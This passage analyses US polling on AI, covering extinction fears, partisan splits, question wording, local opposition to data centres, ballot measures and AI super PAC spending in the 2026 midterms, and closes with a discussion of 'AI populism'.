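At the low point in late 2024, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Those who claimed this knowledge had presumably heard more warnings than most, so their greater concern is weak evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect. The evidence is weak because the poll did not follow the same people over time, and their concern may have been higher before.

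### Liberals have become more afraid and conservatives have not

National figures near 45% don't show how far liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

Concern has not fallen among either conservatives or liberals, which is evidence against a general loss of belief in the danger. Over three years of warnings, conservatives' concern stayed the same and liberals' rose by 19 points. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, that rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. But national concern was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023, so either people in the political middle had become less concerned or much of the rise among liberals came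 after April 2026.

The party figures are consistent with both possibilities. In April 2026, YouGov found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction. Each group had about 300 to 400 people, so the gap between the two main parties was well within sampling error. The parties were far apart in late September, when YouGov asked about AI's risks in general. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

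Liberals' increased worry about extinction does not necessarily mean that the warnings persuaded them. Democrats' general concern about AI rose too, perhaps because the presidency changed hands. A liberal may have come to fear AI because of who owns it or which politicians favour it, rather than because of any researcher's argument. Conservatives were as worried about extinction as before, even though Republicans' general concern about AI fell over those years. Conservatives and Republicans overlap only partly, but warming to AI does not seem to have made conservatives feel any safer from it.

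### What people mean when they say they are concerned

The question "How concerned are you?" is ambiguous. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may truthfully answer "very concerned" because it would be so terrible. Someone else may think extinction is quite likely in the distant future and not worry about it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that YouGov's respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some combination.

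Rethink Priorities therefore ran its own poll in April 2023 with separate questions. It recruited participants through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and used a statistical model to estimate from 2,444 participants' answers how all American adults would have responded. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about negative effects of any kind from AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. An estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years.

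Other pollsters' questions from the same year produced much higher figures. The highest came from a YouGov poll that asked whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, as reported in a radio station's news item (WIOD's *Poll*, 2023). In the table, the estimates with a time limit are from Rethink Priorities and the rest are from YouGov.

| What people judged | Month in 2023 | Share agreeing |
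|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | April | 46% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI will end humanity | April | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | April | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | April | 9% |

YouGov got nearly the same result whether it asked about concern or likelihood, so the ambiguity of "concerned" cannot explain most of the gap between its figures and Rethink Priorities'. Time limits in the questions matter more, and the answer options probably do too. People who think extinction only slightly likely could say so to Rethink Priorities but might have settled for "somewhat likely" at YouGov. When a question asks what "could" happen someday, anyone who does not rule it out can agree. Quinnipiac University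 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that figure may also include people who merely do not rule it out.

Recent polls on likelihood disagree just as widely. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% said it was very or somewhat likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 called extinction from AI likely. Most of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked and whom they asked, because belief can hardly have halved in eight months while YouGov's measure of concern barely moved.

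Some answers are inconsistent with each other. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov first asked about the end of humanity without naming a cause, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 46% were concerned that AI would end humanity, although anyone who fears extinction by AI must also fear extinction. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more convincing than the broader event that includes it. A YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens from February 2026 may show the same effect. It found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, four points below the figure for AI a month later, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

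People might also hide what they believe for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they would not admit to. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who expressed that view themselves. The gap may mean that some people hid their view, or just that respondents overestimated how many others held it.

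### AI among the other ways humanity might end

Americans rate several other threats above AI. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by the share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war led with 66% each, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below AI.

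A quarter of respondents expressed concern about an alien invasion, so some of the 46% concerned about AI must be people ready to worry about whatever the pollster names. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Leaving them out would reduce the figure for AI to 40% ((46 − 10) ÷ 90), so they inflate the number but don't account for most of it.

When people have to choose between threats, far fewer pick AI. YouGov (2025) polled 1,128 adult citizens in mid-August and let them name up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, then climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16%, one point above volcanoes and tsunamis. Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in 2023, and AI came last of the five specific threats it listed, with 4% against 42% for nuclear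 war.

Rankings of this kind understate fear of AI among people who fear something else more. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI, even though liberals are more concerned about it. But 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

### Why people who fear extinction go on using AI

The most frequent users of AI have also been among the most worried about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not just more anxious about everything. Age may explain part of the gap, because young adults were more worried at the time and probably used AI more.

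Continuing to use AI is weak evidence that a person doesn't sincerely fear it. One person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without reducing the danger. People may also see little connection between a program that drafts their emails and a future system that escapes human control. Many seem comfortable with AI as long as a person is involved. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81% preferred to rely on AI and a human together to read medical scans, and only 3% preferred AI alone.

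Comparing worry about extinction with people's other worries about AI gives better evidence that it is weak. In April 2026, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. More were very concerned about each of the fifteen less drastic harms YouGov asked about, from misleading deepfakes (63%) down to the reinforcement of social biases (37%). Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted day-to-day worry about AI better than a belief in extinction did.

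Few people who expect AI to cause extinction treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. These voters believe the risk is real but don't think of it as a pressing political issue. Few people would name nuclear war as a top issue in most elections either, though it heads every list of feared causes of extinction. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned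 *Roe v. Wade*.

Some people may believe the warnings but find the threat too large to think about. Oliver (2026) takes this view in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, after walking around London in September and seeing people reading books as usual. Oliver admits to having no expertise and sees no choice but to believe the serious people who insist the threat is real. Much of the public is probably in the same position. People who fear extinction only because experts fear it would have little other basis for judging the risk if they stopped trusting those experts.

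## Local opposition to data centres

People who dislike AI rarely have an obvious way to act on it, but they can oppose a proposed data centre. The company behind it usually needs permission from local officials, whom residents can lobby, sue or vote out of office. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Companies have built them for decades, but now want many more, and much larger ones, because training and running AI models takes so much computing power. The largest American technology companies will probably spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

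### How opinion turned

In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 randomly selected adults about building an AI data centre in their area. It found that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour, including 7% who were strongly in favour (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

Opinion on data centres is firmer than opinion on AI in general. About half of Gallup's respondents chose the middle answer when asked whether AI does more harm or more good. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 offered a middle answer on local data centres, but only 25% chose it, while 61% opposed the centres and 14% supported them. Opposition also extends beyond people's own communities. In October, about two-thirds of respondents to the ABC News poll opposed new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

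Much of this opposition is new. Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. In 2023, a poll by the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School found that 69% of the state's voters would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that the share had fallen to 35% by late March 2026. Among Democrats it fell by 44 points, to 28%. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.4 points, so chance cannot explain the drop.

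Opinion moved even faster in Wisconsin. The table shows the share of registered voters there who told Marquette Law School (2026) that the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits.

| Wisconsin voters | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 85% |
| Independents | 55% | 76% |
| Republicans | 53% | 55% |
| All | 55% | 70% |

The October question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a planned data centre after local opposition, and the February question did not. The change in wording could have affected the answers, but it would have had to influence Democrats and independents while barely affecting Republicans. The share also kept rising, to 76% in July, according to WisPolitics (2026). In Marquette's national polls, it rose from 62% in January to 69% in April, according to The Center Square.

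### Cancelled and delayed projects

Three organisations keep widely quoted counts of the projects that opponents have stopped, but they use different criteria. Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, counts cancellations that followed local opposition, which it finds by surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Relae, a climate company, counts projects stopped because of community opposition (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Data Center Watch, a tracking project at the research firm 10a Labs, also includes delays (*Q1 2026*, 2026).

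| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 projects | $260 billion by early October |
| Relae | Stopped | 7 projects in the third quarter | 16 projects in the third quarter |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 projects, $156 billion | 75 projects, $130 billion in the first quarter |

All three counts are rising. Heatmap's rose from two cancellations in 2023 to six in 2024, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Opponents also seem to win more often. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, which means about a quarter of them were cancelled. In 2026 the proportion was about half.

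The dollar figures are much less certain. Only about 60% of projects disclose how much their developers plan to invest, so Heatmap thinks its total is too low. It puts cancellations in the third quarter of 2026 at about $130 billion, whereas *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for investment halted in that quarter. Comparing the $260 billion with the $800 billion that technology companies are spending this year would be misleading, because developers would have spread the cancelled investment over several years and may still build some of those projects elsewhere.

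Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment alongside local opposition as reasons projects stall. Despite the opposition, construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant, according to Vincent (2026) in *CBRE*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks. Investors nonetheless take the opposition seriously. Axios reported that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley told clients that public pushback was becoming a "binding constraint".

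### Moratoria and ballot measures

Opponents have also sought rules that cover every project in a town or state. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to temporarily ban large new data centres. The governor's order lasts for up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air. It covers data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Texas, a far more conservative state, has also paused permits for large data centres. Maine's legislature passed a pause in April, but the governor vetoed it.

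Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Halper and colleagues note that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed a nationwide moratorium. It had little chance of passing while Republicans held both houses of Congress.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, and on 40 of the measures they chose to limit data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved restrictions or statements of opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, such as four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of certain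 developments. All six local votes held earlier in the year had also gone against data centres.

These results exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is, because residents organise votes where they are already unhappy. By September, citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). A campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed, but in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

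The votes are still better evidence of mobilisation than packed planning meetings, which attract the people who care most. Many people who voted on the measures had probably come to choose senators and governors. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centres (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). That is close to the share opposed in Gallup's national sample, so the opposition extends well beyond a few activists.

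### A battlefield in Virginia

The Prince William Digital Gateway would have been one of the largest data centre developments in the United States, with as many as 37 buildings beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in northern Virginia. By 2023 Prince William County had changed its zoning to allow nearly 30 million square feet of data centres there, and the developers QTS and Compass had submitted plans.

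Residents objected loudly, and a QTS event to explain its plans was cancelled over fears of protest, according to DCist. Conservationists also objected, and one called the project "the biggest threat" to national park land in Virginia. The county then defended its zoning decision in court for years, until its board of supervisors voted in April 2026 to drop the appeals. *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the project as abandoned.

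When the residents began their fight, more than two-thirds of Virginia's voters were still comfortable with a data centre in their own community. Fierce local resistance is therefore poor evidence of what a state's wider public thinks. The dispute was also largely about the location, and many people would have objected to 37 warehouses of any kind beside a Civil War battlefield. But by the time the county gave up, most of the state's voters sided with its opponents.

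### What supporters say about jobs, taxes and electricity

Supporters of local data centres most often mention jobs, which 55% of them cited in Gallup's follow-up survey in April, while 13% cited tax revenue. Many critics agree that data centres create jobs. In the Post-Schar poll, 56% of Virginia voters said data centres had a positive effect on job growth, though only 35% would be comfortable living near a new one. Support for tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37%.

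The tax argument is strongest in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centre revenue has helped cut property taxes by 30% over a decade. Even there, 51% of voters thought the centres were making their tax bills worse. Terry Clower, a professor of public policy at the Schar School, found this surprising and blamed technology companies for explaining themselves badly. But states also give up revenue to attract data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection that Texas's sales tax exemption will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, has resisted calls to end her state's exemption, warning that Virginia could lose projects and revenue and might break its contracts. In a July poll by the VCU Wilder School (2026), 72% of the state's voters opposed the exemption.

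Electricity is the hardest issue for the industry. Studies cited by Fortune (2026) in June project that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover wires and other costs. If wholesale power made up half of a bill, the increase would be between 3% and about 15%. Supporters can reply that data centres also help pay for the grid, which could lower other customers' bills, depending on the terms the data centres get. New York's policy would require large developers to contribute to grid upgrades.

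Some supporters of data centres think the opposition comes from fear or ignorance. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that President Trump said communities rejecting data centres wanted to end up "backwards and poor". The mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a data centre is also in dispute, compared opponents to people who once feared railways and television. The Badger Institute's *Plethora of polls show ‘emotional response to arguments,’ says Port mayor* adds that voters know little about the subject. Yet Marquette found that voters who had heard a lot about data centres were about as likely as those who had heard nothing to say the costs outweighed the benefits (74% and 73%). Those who had heard a lot were also much more likely than other voters to see no benefits at all (42% against 17%).

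### Whether the target is AI or the building

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their reasons in their own words, a minority cited AI itself. Most gave reasons people often have for opposing a large, noisy facility that uses scarce resources. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About a fifth feared for the local quality of life, and a similar share named higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI.

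AI came up far more often in Wisconsin, where Marquette gave voters a list of five costs and let them choose two. Water came first with 52%, but 45% chose the statement that AI "is not something we should develop", compared with 35% for higher electricity prices. Part of the difference comes from the list. Respondents chose 1.83 costs each on average, so random choices would have given each item about 37%. Many people evidently agree with an objection to AI when they see it listed, even though they think of water and power first.

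The Annenberg survey offers a better test because it tracked opinions of both AI and local data centres over the same months. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). A growing dislike of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also compares people by how much they use AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed local data centres at similar rates, 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users. If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition, heavy users should have been much more tolerant of data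 centres.

Attitudes to AI still seem to affect how many people oppose data centres. In Marquette's February poll, 79% of voters who thought AI was developing too quickly said the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, compared with 45% of other voters. If the first group had answered as the others did, the overall figure would have been 45% instead of 70%. Worry about AI's pace probably accounts for at most that 25-point difference, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as party.

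Gallup asked an almost identically worded question about nuclear power plants in the same survey, which gives a baseline for opposition to large, unwelcome facilities. It found that 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data centre. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Combining the answers published by Gallup (2026) shows that the gap was about as wide among Republicans (63% opposed a data centre and 43% a nuclear plant) as among Democrats (75% and 57%), so partisan feeling does not explain it. The gap might reflect hostility to AI, but it might also arise because a nuclear plant supplies electricity and a data centre consumes it.

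Ordinary resistance to nearby construction cannot be the whole explanation either. People who only wanted data centres built elsewhere would not oppose new ones across the United States, as two-thirds of respondents did in the ABC News poll. Higher power bills could account for some of that wider opposition, since they reach households far from any site. But local nuisances can hardly explain why Wisconsin's Democrats turned against data centres so much faster than its Republicans. The two explanations probably work together, because people who see little good in AI have less reason to put up with noise or higher bills for its sake. In Marquette's poll, helping the United States lead in AI was the least popular of the five benefits listed (18%).

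The opposition meets the tests of worsening opinion and of action, and some of it is populist in tone. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, told Ruddock that voters blamed "the same people who are closing our schools" for giving billions to data centres. A conservative government worker in Virginia told the Washington Post that "money and greed" were driving the boom, and a liberal retiree there complained about paying for corporations. Two-thirds of Virginia's voters want to end the tax incentives, but many of them may simply think the state is making a bad deal.

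## The elections of November 2026 and the dispute over AI populism

On the day they voted on data centres, Americans also elected a new Congress. The results are hard to read as a verdict on AI because candidates stand for many other things, but the campaigns show how far politicians thought the issue could win votes. In 2024 AI had come up mostly as a means of deception. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* describes deepfakes of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump and automated calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote.

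In 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients, gives them 256 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 169, and 55 in the Senate to 44, with a few races undecided. The firm attributes the result to many factors but calls AI "a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on utility bills that people linked to data centres, and on children's use of chatbots.

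### How candidates campaigned on AI

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) appeared in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, a few days before the vote. It reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics by money spent, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the guidance it posts for outside groups. Its main attack was that Republicans had backed a bill giving data centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks.

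President Trump sided with the AI industry. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that in September he said a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. Some Republicans campaigned against AI companies anyway. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI, and a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres.

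Extinction came up too, though less often than jobs and bills. One ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

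### Two networks of AI money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

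Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, but much of its money also comes from the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated group, Public First Action. Sledge notes that the company barred the group from spending that money on elections.

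The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, more than it spent on any other race. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supports much of what Leading the Future opposes. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

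After the primaries, the networks avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Objections from OpenAI's staff also contributed to the retreat by leading Brockman to withdraw a $25 million donation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. It even spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". Meanwhile, smaller pro-safety groups were growing, and one, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

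### Who won

Super PACs often advertise high win rates, which mean little if the PACs mostly back candidates who are certain to win. Competitive races are a better guide to whether AI money helped. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, the model for the AI groups, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, a combined win rate of 91%.

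*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed twelve competitive races the morning after the election, and AI groups had spent money in nine of them. In the table, "primary" means the group spent its money on the contest for the Republican nomination.

| Race | AI group and spending | Side it took | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, about $4.1 million | Republican | Democrat |
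| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and others, $81,000 | Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | Republican | Democrat |
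| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina District 1 | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First, $600,000 | Against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | Republican | Republican |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Republican lost in eight of the nine races. Public First, which supports regulation, backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that safety groups "won big", but they benefited from backing more Democrats in a Democratic year, and their largest bet had failed in June.

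White's headline figure could also mislead. In the twelve races, the crypto and AI industries together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto's $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone made up more than 85% of the losing-side total.

South Carolina is the most plausible case of AI money hurting the candidate it backed. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending there at $4.8 million, somewhat above White's count. The Republican, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", a nickname that made the industry's support a liability. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, which had long seemed unwinnable for them too, and the AI groups had spent almost nothing in Kansas.

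### How much AI weighed with voters

Hardly anyone names AI as the most important issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena University that let voters answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. AI ranked joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In battleground states the share for AI was higher, but still under 1%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

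On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

Hashim and colleagues stress that AI nonetheless ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Rankings this far down the list are unreliable, because half a percent of a 1,000-person sample is five people, and two or three different answers could move an issue several places. Hashim and colleagues make a stronger case that AI has grown as an issue, since it affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election.

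CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. This can be consistent with the findings above, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but only one the most important. Both results fit an issue that many people care about a little. Such an issue affects the choice only if the candidates seem to differ on it, so when both criticise data centres, a voter who hates data centres has no reason to prefer either.

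CBS News says opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed one in their community voted Democratic. That is weak evidence in a year when Democrats did so well. Suppose that 54% of all voters chose the Democrat. If the issue changed no votes and opponents of data centres voted like everyone else, 54% of them would have chosen the Democrat too. The poll also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

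As with gun control, a small group can decide a close race if it cares enough. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told followers that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. So far, AI seems less likely to have this effect. If 1% of voters put AI first and all of them switched from one candidate to the other because of it, the margin would change by 2 points, enough to decide a very close race. But many would probably have supported the same candidate anyway, so the real effect would be smaller.

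Observers disagree about how much AI affected the elections. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes "except for certain local races and ballot measures". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes those victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, arguing that AI touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

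The middle position is plausible but hard to test, because voters angry about prices or corruption had reason to vote Democratic regardless of AI. A useful test would compare similar districts where Democrats did and did not campaign on AI. Without such a test, Hashim's verdict fits the polls best. The campaigns' advertising shows that professionals expected campaigning on AI to help, but professionals can be wrong, or can pick a topic because it won't alienate their own supporters.

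The election may affect AI more than the issue affected how people voted. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine the government's handling of AI and the companies' safety practices. Hashim expects a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 55 or 56 seats the Democrats would have to win over four or five Republicans, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

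### The idea of AI populism

In April 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun named the discontent "AI populism" and defined it as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" and not only as a normal technology. AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public for purposes such as layoffs and surveillance. They do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless taxis are a little safer, because they object to the change in society that comes with the tools. The Substack essay *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* includes the passage alongside other explanations.

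The definition closely matches Mudde's account of populism. It also implies that people who reject AI as a political project will stay hostile to it even when they find it useful. The surveys are consistent with that, since chatbot use has grown but Americans have not become fonder of AI, and heavy users oppose local data centres almost as often as people who never use it. But people who fear for jobs or electricity bills would behave the same way even if they didn't see AI as a political project.

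Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, sees AI populism as ordinary populism. Merchant doubts that people are forming a new worldview, and thinks they see AI as extending a system that was already unfair and speeding up the unfairness. The New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg adds that Americans in particular should be hostile to AI because they know their government is too rigid to handle it or spread its benefits.

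If Merchant is right, the hostility should ease when workers get a reliable share of the gains, but if Sun is right, that may not be enough, because people resent having had no say. The Substack essay supports Merchant's remedy, calling for shorter hours, higher wages and taxes on AI profits. It also argues that Chinese people are relaxed about AI because they trust their elites to deliver results. South Korea is hard to explain with any theory based on trust, because people there are enthusiastic about AI without much trust in companies.

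### Whether Americans connect AI with a rigged economy

The most detailed American data on the link come from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* argues that voters see the cost of living and AI as "one unified threat" from a system that already favours the elite. The firm surveyed several thousand people at a time through online panels between December 2025 and March 2026. The table breaks down their answers by how they voted in the 2024 presidential election.

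| Share who said | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Tech companies should pay for the jobs AI eliminates | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |

When leaders in government and technology say AI will not cause widespread job losses, 67% of people distrust the statement and 26% trust it.

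These answers show that a message linking AI to a rigged economy would find a large audience, but not that voters already link the two. Blue Rose asked different samples about the rigged economy in December and about AI companies in March, so nobody can tell from the published figures how many people held both views. If the two samples were alike, at least a fifth of Harris voters think the country is rigged for the elite but did not choose workers over tech profits (88% minus 67%), and some Trump voters must have chosen workers without thinking the country is rigged.

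The wording also helped, because the alternative to helping workers was to let companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people were likely to pick. Other answers suggest that respondents were expressing a mood. More people were worried about themselves or a relative losing a job to AI in the next year (56%) than about losing one for any reason (52%), which is inconsistent if both answers measure the same sort of worry.

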